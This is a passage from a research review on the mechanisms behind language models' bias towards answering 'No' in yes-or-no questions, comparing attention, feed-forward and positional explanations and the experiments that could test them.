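Averaged over all pairs, a correction from another prompt format slightly increased the bias, so the preference isn't a single constant that belongs to the model. The success rates probably exaggerate how poorly corrections transfer, since the test also covered questions with three or four options, and 80% of a tiny gain in accuracy is hard to reproduce reliably. Still, the poor transfer counts against the strictest version of this account. The bAbI result also counts against it, because the empty input revealed only part of the bias that Llama showed on real questions.

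A cleaner test is a prompt that contains neither "Yes" nor "No". A model's standing preference for one answer should still appear there, while attention to those words in the instruction can't affect the answer. One of Bhatt and Ivanova's three formats is just the question, but they show the shares of "Yes" and "No" answers only for the format with worked examples, which contains both words.

Other evidence suggests that errors can arise late in the model, after it has computed the right answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on 80 questions about cause and effect. Simple classifiers recovered the right causal direction from the models' internal states with at least 94% accuracy. Mistral 7B got every question right when answering "A" or "B", but only half when answering "Yes" or "No".

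The researchers took 42 questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong in the yes or no format and replaced the model's internal state at layer 27, close to the output, with one that carried the right answer. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 when they inserted a random state. The remaining errors may arise after layer 27. But the result doesn't show that the output weights favour a word, because heads that copy an answer word could also have shaped the original state.

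### Feed-forward layers

A model can also store a preference in its feed-forward layers, which hold much of what it learns in training. Each of these layers contains thousands of fixed vectors. For a given input, the layer multiplies every vector $u_i$ by a coefficient $m_i$ and adds the results to the residual stream:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i\,u_i$$

A vector that points towards "No" raises that word's logit whenever the vector's coefficient is positive. If the coefficient hardly changes from question to question, the vector adds a nearly constant bias towards "No" that doesn't depend on attention to any token.

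Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, looked for such vectors in Llama 2 7B. They converted each vector into logits, kept only the vectors whose ten highest-scoring tokens included the answer labels, and added up the labels' logits. On film reviews, "positive" had a higher total than "negative", and the model chose it more often. Both the gap in totals and the imbalance in answers were larger for "good" and "bad". For "satisfied" and "disappointed", both the totals and the answers leaned toward "disappointed". The match is striking because the totals don't depend on any prompt, though it covers only three pairs.

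The researchers also found biased attention heads. They then removed vectors and heads that contributed to the answer, favoured one label and varied little between inputs. Averaged over 12 test sets, with one worked example per label in the prompt, accuracy changed as follows:

| What they removed | Average accuracy | Accuracy on SST-2 film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.1% | 87.2% |
| Biased feed-forward vectors | 68.4% | 94.2% |
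| Biased attention heads | 69.7% | 94.2% |
| Both | 70.5% | 94.5% |

Removing the heads helped more on average, mostly because of large gains on a few datasets. On SST-2, removing either the vectors or the heads alone gave nearly the whole improvement. So a bias that disappears when some heads are changed may still have other sources. If several components push the model toward the same answer, reducing any one of them may be enough to bring the total close to balance.

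Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, make a stronger claim about the role of feed-forward layers. They studied why GPT-2 models choose "A" in multiple-choice questions, using only questions where "A" was wrong. GPT-2 Large still chose it at least 97% of the time on all five test sets. They traced the preference to a few vectors in late feed-forward layers and to some attention heads. One vector in layer 34 of GPT-2 Large favoured "A" in every test set, and the tokens it promoted most included "A" and "An".

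When Li and Gao edited this vector, accuracy on five-option questions rose to almost 100%. Swapping one head's attention between "A" and the correct letter was far less effective. In GPT-2 Medium, the swap corrected over 90% of the answers on one artificial test set but at most 28% on the others. Li and Gao conclude that feed-forward layers play the larger role.

This comparison is unfair. The edit subtracted the output vector for "A" once and added eight times the vector for another letter, which the paper's notation describes as the correct choice. If so, the edit supplied the answer rather than only removing a bias. That would explain the implausibly high accuracy, since GPT-2 Large averaged only 43% with two worked examples and no edit. The experiment shows that a large enough change to one feed-forward vector can control the answer, but it is unclear how much of the original preference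 came from that vector.

Removing vectors without adding anything is a better test. *Benford's Curse* (2025) does this to study language models' tendency to produce the digit 1 too often. It scores every feed-forward neuron by how strongly its output favours each digit, then switches off the 0.01% that most favour 1, and only while the model is writing a number. The same procedure would work for neurons that favour "No".

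Feed-forward layers don't always have the larger effect, though. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) replaced the outputs of individual layers at the last position on 160 pairs of prompts, and feed-forward layers affected the answer less than attention layers did. The feed-forward layers mainly promoted the right answer, although the researchers had expected them to suppress the wrong one.

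The feed-forward account and the attention account can also both be true of the same bias. An attention head may write a signal for "No" that raises the coefficient of a vector in a later feed-forward layer, and that vector may then produce most of the bias. Removing the vector would reduce the bias even though the bias began with attention to the instruction. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the vector keeps its coefficient when no head can attend to the answer words.

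### The first or last option

"No" is the last option in "Yes or No", so a general preference for the last option would look like negative bias. Zhao and colleagues found a similar preference in GPT-3, which strongly favoured the answers from the last worked examples in its prompt. After three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews "Negative". When it completed facts after four examples, it repeated the answers from the last two 14 and 16 percentage points too often, and those from the first two 8 to 9 points too often.

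Zhou and colleagues found an attention head that could contribute to the same bias by favoring a position in the prompt. Head 29 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B gave more attention to the last of two examples whatever the right answer was, and continued to do so when they reversed the order. Another head in the same layer responded to the content of the two examples. For 35 of 40 test reviews, it attended to the example whose label was the right answer.

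Position is therefore an alternative to the claim that heads look for the word "No", but not to attention in general. The preferred option need not be the last one, since the Google models in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* favoured the first.

Recency can't explain Bhatt and Ivanova's results. The worked examples in all four of their yes or no prompts had "No" as the first answer and "Yes" as the second, yet the models leaned towards "No". A preference for the first answer or for the word "No" itself could explain this.

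### A habit of saying "No" when unsure

Training may also teach a model to reject what it can't confirm. This would often be sensible, since most possible answers to a question are wrong, and people usually want an assistant to be careful about endorsing claims. Song and colleagues found the largest surplus of "No" answers where models lacked the relevant knowledge, which fits this account well. They leave the role of training to future work.

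A constant push towards "No" would produce much the same pattern, as noted earlier. The two explanations differ in what they predict for the logits. Suppose that knowledge adds 4 to the logit gap in favour of the right answer when the model knows a fact, but only 0.5 when it barely has a clue, and that something adds a constant 1 towards "No":

| | Gap when "No" is right | Gap when "Yes" is right | Average gap | Answers |
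|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact | 5.0 | −3.0 | 1 | All correct |
| Barely has a clue | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Always "No" |

The answers go from perfect to completely one-sided, although the push towards "No" is the same in both rows. If the model has instead learned to say "No" when unsure, the average gap should be larger in the second row. Bhatt and Ivanova's method already calculates such averages, so applying it separately to known and unknown questions would help distinguish the explanations, which accuracy alone can't do.

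A learned habit could also operate through attention. A signal for "I don't know this" might enter the queries of later heads and direct them to "No" in the instruction. The bias would then come from training, with attention as the mechanism. Deleting "No" from the instruction would weaken such a habit, but not one that acts directly on the output.

There is some evidence about which stage of training matters. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports on a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which chat models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". Training a model to be a cautious assistant could plausibly cause both. But in Bhatt and Ivanova's comparison, instruction-tuned models usually gave more balanced answers than their base models. On bAbI, the bias was 0.131 in the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.410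 in the base version. Instruction tuning evidently did not create that bias, though it might create others, especially on moral questions.

### Attention to other parts of the prompt

Attention can also affect how often a model answers "Yes" even when no head attends more to one answer word than the other. The best evidence comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Many of them have the opposite bias and say "yes" far too often. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this bias to attention that goes to neither the image nor the question.

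Chan and colleagues' main model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, receives its input in three parts: a system part containing the start marker and a standard message, then the image, then the user's question. In models of this type, the system part often receives more than 70% of all attention, much of it in attention sinks. They suspected that this leaves too little attention for the image and the question.

They tested this by taking all the attention from the system part in the last eight of the model's 32 layers and dividing it between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had. If the system part had 0.7, the image 0.2 and the question 0.1, the new shares would be 0, 0.67 and 0.33. For comparison, they also removed the system part's attention without redistributing it.

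They used six test sets of paired questions, in which a small change to the image or the question changes the right answer. The table gives their results for the original model, after removal alone and after redistribution. The sensitivities are calculated from the published figures with the formula given earlier, assuming every reply was "yes" or "no".

| Test set | "Yes" is right | "Yes" answers: original / removed / redistributed | Accuracy: original / removed / redistributed | Sensitivity: original / redistributed |
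|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34% | 45% / 44% / 33% | 84% / 84% / 88% | 2.2 / 2.3 |
| HallusionBench | 42% | 90% / 89% / 60% | 46% / 46% / 53% | 0.2 / 0.3 |
| MME | 50% | 42% / 41% / 29% | 79% / 79% / 73% | 1.7 / 1.6 |
| NaturalBench | 50% | 86% / 85% / 67% | 60% / 61% / 66% | 1.0 / 0.9 |
| SugarCrepe | 50% | 92% / 92% / 86% | 58% / 58% / 63% | 1.6 / 1.5 |
| Winoground | 50% | 95% / 95% / 75% | 53% / 54% / 58% | 0.8 / 0.5 |

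Moving attention from the system part to the image and the question lowered the share of "yes" answers on all six sets and raised accuracy on five. It made performance worse on MME because the model already answered "yes" too rarely there. Removing attention from the system part without reallocating it had almost no effect, so the benefit came from the added attention to the image and the question, and the system tokens were not causing the bias themselves.

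Chan and colleagues suggest that the original model relies on a coarse impression of its inputs, and that redistribution gives it access to finer detail. They think MME differs because a coarse impression is often enough there, for instance to recognise a landmark. A simpler explanation, which the sensitivities support, is that redistribution mainly made "yes" less likely. This helped where the model said "yes" too often and hurt elsewhere. The sensitivities changed little, and on Winoground the model became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

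Results from POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in an image, fit the same explanation. Redistribution reduced "yes" answers in all three parts of the test, but it raised accuracy only in the part where the original model clearly said "yes" too often (58% of the time, when "yes" was correct for half the questions).

Two further observations suggest that redistribution mostly affected the yes or no answer, not the model's understanding of the image. On the NaturalBench questions with answers "A" and "B", it raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 5.8 on the yes or no questions. In another example, the model had to say whether a picture of a pizza with strawberries showed a normal scene. Its answer changed from "yes" to "no", but both explanations described the topping as unusual.

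Chan and colleagues didn't measure attention to the words "yes" and "no", so it could still be responsible for the bias. The prompts ask for a yes or no answer, so these words are in the question part and can receive some of the redistributed attention. If heads attend more to "no" than to "yes" there, increasing both attention weights by the same factor would strengthen the push towards "no" without changing their ratio.

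One of their other experiments makes it an unlikely explanation for the whole effect. They moved all the system attention to the image and none to the question, so the weights on the answer words did not change in the heads they modified. "Yes" answers on HallusionBench still fell from 90% to 66%. Moving the attention to the question instead reduced them to 39%, so the question also mattered, whether through the answer words or the rest of its text. In either case, attention could still have shifted indirectly between layers. But changing attention can evidently reduce a yes or no bias without targeting the answer words. This is relevant to NASA, which can also redirect heads to any token.

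The effect didn't extend to every model. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a related model with better training, improved on the same five sets but got much worse on MME. In the larger LLaVA-1.5 13B, redistribution increased "yes" answers on three of the five sets tested, although moving system attention to only the image or only the question still helped on the two sets for which Chan and colleagues report those results. In Qwen2-VL 7B, which is from a different family, accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points on every set. The location of the change also mattered, as redistribution in the first half of LLaVA-1.5 7B was consistently harmful.

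Chan and colleagues recommend testing text-only models, where the attention sink at the start marker plays a similar role. If too little attention to the question contributes to negative bias, moving attention from the start marker to the question should reduce the surplus of "No" answers, even if the attention to "Yes" and "No" stays the same.

### What each explanation predicts

The table applies to a model that leans towards "No" when the prompt offers "Yes or No". If the prompt contains neither word, researchers can still compare the logits for "Yes" and "No".

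| Cause of the lean | Prompt contains neither answer word | Prompt offers "No or Yes" | Most distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the word "No" in the instruction | Lean mostly disappears | Still towards "No" | Blocking attention to the two words removes the lean |
| Standing preference for the output word | Lean remains | Still towards "No" | One correction works across prompts and test sets |
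| Feed-forward vectors that favour "No" | Lean remains if the vectors stay active | Still towards "No" | Removing the vectors reduces the lean while attention stays the same |
| Preference for the last option | Lean disappears | Moves towards "Yes" | The lean follows the last option even with other answer words |
| Habit of saying "No" when unsure | Lean remains on questions the model can't answer | Still towards "No" | The average logit gap grows as knowledge decreases |
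| Attention to other parts of the prompt | Lean can remain | Usually still towards "No" | Moving attention between other tokens changes the lean while the weights on "Yes" and "No" stay fixed |

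## What would show that attention causes the bias, and what has been tried?

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output even before today's chatbots existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the weights are an explanation, words with large weights should also be important by other measures, and different weights should lead to different outputs. They mainly tested BiLSTMs, older networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer to combine what was read.

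Neither condition held reliably. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and a gradient-based measure of its importance was only about 0.4. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but Jain and Wallace could move the attention to entirely different words and get the same output. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

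In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, one text at a time, and so hadn't shown that a trained model could attend in this way. They also argued that finding another attention pattern doesn't rule out the original one as an explanation, because attention can provide one explanation among several.

They then ran tests of their own. In one, they trained the same network with equal weights on all words. In another, they gave fixed weights to a much simpler model that looks at each word without its neighbours. Some of these weights came from the ordinary network. Others came from an "adversary", a network that they had trained to make the same predictions with very different attention. The table shows F1 scores:

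| Test set | Network, learned weights | Network, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, learned weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

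The learned weights helped the simple model on every dataset, so they weren't arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much less useful on three of the four. But equal weights reduced the original network's performance only slightly on the film reviews and made almost no difference on two sets of news articles, so attention can't explain much about how the network does those tasks.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that most of this debate concerned text classification, and attention matters far more in tasks such as translation. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, defend attention as an explanation in transformers, provided one first isolates the part of the attention matrix that affects the output.

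Different patterns of attention to "Yes" and "No" can give the same answer. The toy head with weights of 0.30 on "No" and 0.10 on "Yes" pushes by 0.4 towards "No", and so would a head with weights of 0.50 and 0.30. The causal claim requires only that removing the inequality between the weights would reduce the surplus of "No" answers, so it can hold even if other patterns would give the same answers. Jain and Wallace's results are a good reason to test this, but they don't show how the test would turn out.

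### Heads that attend but add little

Another reason for caution is that a head can attend strongly to a word and still add almost nothing to the residual stream if the word's value vector is close to zero. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding such heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. For each input, they set the outputs of the suspected heads to zero. On average, they could do this to more than 12% of a model's heads while keeping its MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original.

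In 8 of the 14 models, the best way to find inactive heads was to compare the length of each head's output vector with those of other heads in its layer. Looking only for heads with an attention sink at the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads.

In a model with 1,024 heads, 12% is about 120 heads. Some heads with a high negative attention score could be among them, since the score is computed without value vectors. Measuring the length of their output vectors would be a quick way to check. But a head that makes no difference to MMLU could still affect a yes or no bias, because a small constant push toward one answer changes the output when yes and no have nearly equal probability.

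### Swapping the words

The easiest test is to change "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", as *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* did, and to measure both attention and answers. If the bias and the extra attention both shift to "Yes", the heads attend more to one position in the prompt, whichever word is there. If only one shifts, attention to the two words does not control the bias.

If both stay with "No", the result is consistent with the hypothesis, but also with a standing preference for outputting "No". Separating these explanations requires changing the attention itself.

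### Blocking and equalising attention

*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) describes a standard way to block attention from one token to another. The researchers set the attention score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes the pair's attention weight zero, and the head's other weights from the first token grow so that they still sum to 1.

Blocking attention only to "No" would be hard to interpret, because it can reduce the surplus even if unequal attention didn't cause it. The table shows the push towards "No" from three toy heads. The first two copy both words with a strength of 2, and the third copies "Yes" with a strength of 6.

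| Head (weight on "No" / "Yes") | Unchanged | "No" blocked | "Yes" blocked | Both blocked | Weights equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal attention (0.30 / 0.10) | 0.40 | −0.29 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal attention (0.20 / 0.20) | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Unequal attention, strong "Yes" (0.30 / 0.10) | 0 | −0.86 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.80 |

Blocking "No" pushes the answer towards "Yes" in all three cases, even when the head attended to both words equally and had no bias.

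Blocking both words is more informative, because it removes whatever net push the head gets from them. Equalising replaces both weights with their average and leaves the rest of the head's attention alone. Together, the two changes distinguish several possibilities:

| Both words blocked | Weights equalised | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lean disappears | Lean disappears | Unequal attention to the words causes the lean |
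| Lean disappears | Lean remains | The words matter, but the heads copy "No" more strongly than "Yes" |
| Lean remains | Lean remains | The cause is elsewhere, or in heads that nobody edited |
| Lean remains | Lean moves towards "Yes" | Extra attention to "No" was offsetting stronger copying of "Yes" |

The effect of blocking attention also depends on which positions are blocked. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of vision-language models, blocked attention from the final token to the question. The question could still influence the answer, because tokens in between had already attended to it and the final token could attend to them. In the example prompt, the full stop at position 13 can pass on information about "No" in the same way. To remove this route, researchers would have to block attention to "No" from positions 13 to 28, and attention to "Yes" from positions 11 to 28, since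 "or" and "No" can also attend to "Yes".

If attention to "Yes" and "No" were blocked in every head, the model would lose the information about which answers the prompt permits, and its answers might change for that reason alone. It is better to edit only the suspected heads and, as a control, to block attention to an unimportant word such as "or". A less disruptive variant moves the blocked weight to the first token, which already receives much of the attention. To keep the model in a fairly normal state, *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses a broader version that lets a head attend only to the first token and the current one.

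Some philosophers of explanation would object to all these tests. *The elephant in the interpretability room* reports an argument that attention can't be a causal explanation because nobody can change it while keeping every other variable fixed. This is less of a problem in practice. Researchers can isolate the direct effect of an edit by recording the attention of all other heads and holding it at those values, then measure the total effect by letting the other heads react. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) made a similar distinction in a study of gender bias, which changed the attention weights of one head at a time and then of several together.

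### Transplanting one head's output

The result of activation patching depends on which other prompt the head's replacement output comes from. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* paired each plain question with its negated version and chose heads whose attention consistently changed between the two. A similar design for yes or no questions would find heads whose output changes with the answer. It would miss a head that pushes the model toward "No" equally on every question, because that head's output hardly changes from one question to the next.

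A prompt with the answer words in reverse order would work better. Suppose that a head gives 0.30 to "No" and 0.10 to "Yes" when the prompt offers "Yes or No". Researchers could transplant either its whole output from the "No or Yes" prompt or only its attention weights, position by position. If the value vectors are the same in both prompts, the push towards "No" becomes:

| What the head favours | Before | Whole output transplanted | Only attention weights transplanted |
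|---|---|---|---|
| The word "No" | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| The last option | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The two transplants give opposite results for the two kinds of head, so using both would show whether a head attends to the word itself or to its position, and how much this affects the answer.

### Removing heads and comparing with random ones

Ablating a head removes its whole output, including information from words other than "No". If ablating the negative heads reduces the bias, then the heads contribute to it, but possibly for reasons other than their attention to "No".

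The selected heads should be compared with random heads from the same layers, since heads at different depths do different things. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* draws many such random sets and reports the share whose effect is at least as large as that of the selected heads. With only ten random sets, the selected heads would have the largest effect of the eleven sets about 9% of the time by chance. The NASA comparison used only one random set per model.

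A head may contribute to the bias even if removing it alone has no effect, because other heads may take over. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every head in several Llama 3 models an adjustable gate between 0 and 1. They trained all the gates together to improve performance on a task, and repeated this ten times from different starting points. In Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads helped with a set of syntax problems in at least one run, but only 1.4% did so in all ten. Whether a head helps, hinders or does nothing depends on which other heads are active, so researchers should remove negative heads in groups as well as one at a time.

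### The nearest completed experiments

A search found no study that directly edits attention to "Yes" and "No" in the instruction of a text-only model. NASA changes attention through training and can redirect it to any word. Chan and colleagues moved attention between whole parts of the input in vision-language models.

In the closest text-only experiment, which concerned attention between a colour and a fruit, Kamath and colleagues made Claude 3.5 Haiku change its answer about the colour of a banana. Some heads respond when a statement fits together, and others when it doesn't. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the first kind took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the second. They suggest that several checks may have to succeed before the model accepts a statement, while one failure is enough to reject it. If this is common, it could produce a surplus of "No" answers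 even if no head is biased towards the word "No".

In *Option Symbol Matters* (NAACL 2025), Yang, Jian and Li studied causal effects in multiple-choice questions first and attention afterwards. They found that changing only the option labels could greatly change a model's accuracy. Mistral 7B answered 80.4% of one set of reading questions correctly with the labels A to D, but only 54.5% with i to iv. The average gap was about 10 percentage points.

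To find the attention heads responsible, researchers ran a model on a question with one set of labels and replaced one head's activity with that head's activity under another set. They kept the other heads fixed and measured the change in the logits. In Llama 2 7B, only a small fraction of heads had much effect, nearly all of them between layers 15 and 25. The two heads with the largest effects attended almost entirely to the option labels, while heads with smaller effects spread their attention over the text of the question and options.

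The heads that mattered most also attended to the answer symbols, which is encouraging for the hypothesis. But one of the top two heads gave the most attention to the label the model went on to choose, so its attention may be a result of the choice rather than a cause. When Yang and colleagues set the outputs of such heads to zero, accuracy rose slightly. They take this as evidence that the heads cause the sensitivity to labels, but it is fairly weak evidence, since models can lose many heads without getting worse.

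### Steering attention towards part of the prompt

Attention steering shows more directly that attention to words in a prompt can determine the answer. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced PASTA, which lets users emphasise part of a prompt. In selected heads, it multiplies the attention weights on all other tokens by 0.01 and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. To select the heads, the researchers steered each one separately on small training sets and kept those that helped on several tasks.

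One test resembles a choice between two candidate answers. The prompt gave an old fact and a new one, for instance that a man was previously a basketball player but is currently a baseball player, and PASTA emphasised the new fact. With this emphasis, Llama 7B gave the new answer the higher probability in 99.6% of cases, up from 58.5%, and GPT-J, another small model, did so in 98.6%, up from 42.1%. Steering selected attention heads worked better than steering all of them.

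However, the change in attention was very large. The same procedure applied to "Yes" in the toy head would raise the weight on "Yes" from 0.10 to 0.92 and reduce the weight on "No" from 0.30 to 0.03. The result shows that attention can control an answer, but not that the much smaller differences in attention in an unedited model do so.

*The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, used smaller changes to attention. A long prompt contained three messages that each gave a different password, "Yin", "Vin" or "Kin", and the model tended to repeat the first one. The researchers then added a bias to the attention scores of the second message. As they increased it, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to 40%, and the model changed its answer from "Yin" to "Vin".

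Attention-bias optimisation searches for the smallest set of attention biases that makes a chosen answer likely. In a separate test, the researchers took 50 mathematics problems that a model had misread and raised the attention scores of the words it seemed to have overlooked, such as "remaining" in "25% of the remaining". The model then solved 45 of the problems. The researchers chose the words by hand, so a comparison with equally strong boosts to other words would make the result more convincing.

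For yes or no questions, researchers could look for the smallest reduction in the attention score of "No" that removes the bias toward "No". If that reduction is close to the actual difference between the attention scores of "No" and "Yes", unequal attention is a plausible cause. If it has to be several times larger, the difference is probably too small to explain the bias. The published method can't identify which attention heads are responsible, because it applies the same adjustment to all of them. Giving each head its own adjustment made the search unstable.

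### Choosing heads by how much they attend

An audio experiment from September 2026 shows how much the choice of heads can depend on the attention score. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) played recordings of six speakers to three audio language models and asked what one of the speakers had talked about. The models described the right speaker on 6% to 16% of trials. Das then chose 100 heads in each model and shifted their attention towards one speaker's segment.

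He chose the heads by ranking them separately on attention mass, the share of a head's attention that falls on the segment, and on selectivity, the share of its attention to the whole audio that falls on that segment.

| Model | Heads in both top 100s | Right speaker, heads chosen by selectivity | Right speaker, heads chosen by mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 98.3% | 64.7% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 90.7% | 80.7% |
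| Ultravox | 4 | 99.0% | 1.7% |

Depth may account for some or all of the failure in Ultravox, because the two sets of heads were about 17 layers apart. In the other two models, ranking by mass was worse but still useful.

The negative attention score also depends partly on mass, so it could miss heads that give the answer words little attention but have a strong effect. Selectivity wouldn't be the right replacement, since it ranks heads higher when their attention changes with the question and so could miss a fixed preference for "No". Researchers should therefore try several scores and compare the effects of editing the heads each one selects.

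Das also measured where the extra attention came from. With an attention bias strong enough for the full effect in Ultravox, only 17% came from the other speakers' segments. The rest came about equally from the text of the prompt and the attention sink. An edit meant to move attention from "No" to "Yes" could also take attention from elsewhere unless it keeps the combined weight of the two words constant.

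Comparisons with randomly chosen heads were also unreliable. Five random sets of 29 heads, all with the same number of heads per layer, steered Ultravox to the right speaker on 1% to 65% of trials, depending on the set.

### An audit of "bias heads"

Alam's November 2026 audit of a method for finding attention heads that carry social bias is the clearest warning about relying on correlations. The method involves asking a model to choose between two groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. A reply counts as unfair if it picks a group and as fair if it declines. The method scores each head by how strongly its output points in a reference direction, separately for fair and unfair replies. The heads that score highly only on unfair replies are supposed to cause the bias.

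Alam applied the method to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and suspected that it was measuring the length of the replies, since picking a group takes fewer words than declining to. To check, he scored the heads again by comparing long replies with short ones, ignoring fairness. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Four further checks also suggested that the method was measuring length.

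He then tested the explanation with an intervention. He kept the ten selected heads in Qwen and asked the same 60 questions with four prompts, two of which requested long or very short replies. This produced long unfair replies and short fair ones, which had been rare before. Over all replies, the heads' score still had a correlation of −0.758 with length. Within each prompt, the picture was very different:

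| Prompt | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Long reply | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| Very short reply | −0.025 | 0.725 |

With the prompt for very short replies, length explained only 1% of the variance in the score. Over all replies, the choice of prompt among the four explained 64% of the variance, compared with 43% for length alone and 27% for unfairness alone. The strong correlation with length mostly reflected differences between the prompts.

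This still didn't show that the heads carry bias. In 59 of 60 cases, the very short replies that were unfair also named a social group, and those that were fair did not, so the score could have reflected either unfairness or the mention of a group.

Removing the selected heads didn't make the models fairer. Alam tested two versions of the selection in each model on 80 new questions. In Qwen, one version changed almost nothing, and the other turned eight fair replies unfair and no unfair replies fair. In Llama, one version also produced more unfair replies. The other seemed to lower the unfair share from 71% to 58%, but the model had got worse at answering rather than fairer. Alam excluded this version because 31% of the replies had become impossible to classify.

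This null result could mean that the experiment was too weak to detect anything. As a positive control, Alam therefore also removed the heads that scored highly only on fair replies. This turned 8 fair replies into unfair ones in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and none the other way, so the experiment could evidently detect an effect of removing ten heads.

The audit used only 60 questions to select heads, compared with 2,516 in the original study, and covered only two models, both in a compressed 4-bit format. It also examined social bias, using scores based on what heads write, so it isn't direct evidence about attention to "No".

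The problem with pooled data does apply to the correlations that Yu and colleagues calculated across three test sets. Comparing prompts within one set would help, but the audit suggests going further and designing the questions so that length no longer correlates with difficulty. For instance, researchers could add irrelevant text to half of them.

A test on "Yes" and "No" also needs a positive control. Removing heads already known to copy the right answer should change the model's answers. If it doesn't, a failure to reduce the bias by removing negative heads is only weak evidence that those heads don't cause it. Researchers should also count unreadable replies separately, because a damaged model may stop answering "No" without becoming less biased. Yes or no questions are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can measure the logits of the two words exactly instead of labeling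 free text.

### Why would a head prefer "No"?

Even if an intervention succeeded, it would not explain why the heads attend more to "No". Kamath and colleagues developed query-key attributions to answer such questions. They first break the residual stream into features, which are directions that tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild the residual stream from a few active features at a time.

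Because an attention score is the product of a query and a key, it splits into a sum with one term for each pair of features. For the two answer words, leaving out the positional rotation, the difference is

$$s_{\text{No}} - s_{\text{Yes}} = \sum_{m,n} f_m^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, (g_n^{\text{No}} - g_n^{\text{Yes}})$$

Here $f_m$ is the contribution of feature $m$ at the final position, $g_n^{\text{No}}$ and $g_n^{\text{Yes}}$ are the contributions of feature $n$ at the two words, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The sum also includes a constant part and an error that the features don't capture. The largest terms would suggest different explanations:

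| What raises the score of "No" | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The constant part of the query, paired with the word "No" | A fixed preference that doesn't depend on the question |
| A feature for "this is false", paired with "No" | The head follows a judgement made earlier |
| A feature for missing knowledge, paired with "No" | A habit of rejecting when unsure, which works through attention |
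| Features for the order of the options | A preference for a place in the prompt |

Some attention heads have fixed preferences. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found heads that tended to attend to names whatever the query contained, and others that tended to attend to correct answers.

The method also allows a precise test. After a sentence about Aunt Sally, the model normally completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where it affected the attention of selected heads, and the model began to suggest other aunts' names. Researchers could similarly weaken a feature that draws heads to "No" without changing the word's value vectors. If the surplus of "No" answers then shrank, the cause would have to be where the heads attend rather than what they copy.

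The preference may itself come from earlier heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studied how GPT-2 Medium answers questions about the colour of an object in a list. When the researchers intervened on a few heads, later heads that copy the answer paid less attention to the wrong colours. Query-key attributions could help trace such influences, but they explain each attention score separately. A head's attention weights also depend on the scores of all the other tokens, and researchers still have to look for that competition by hand.
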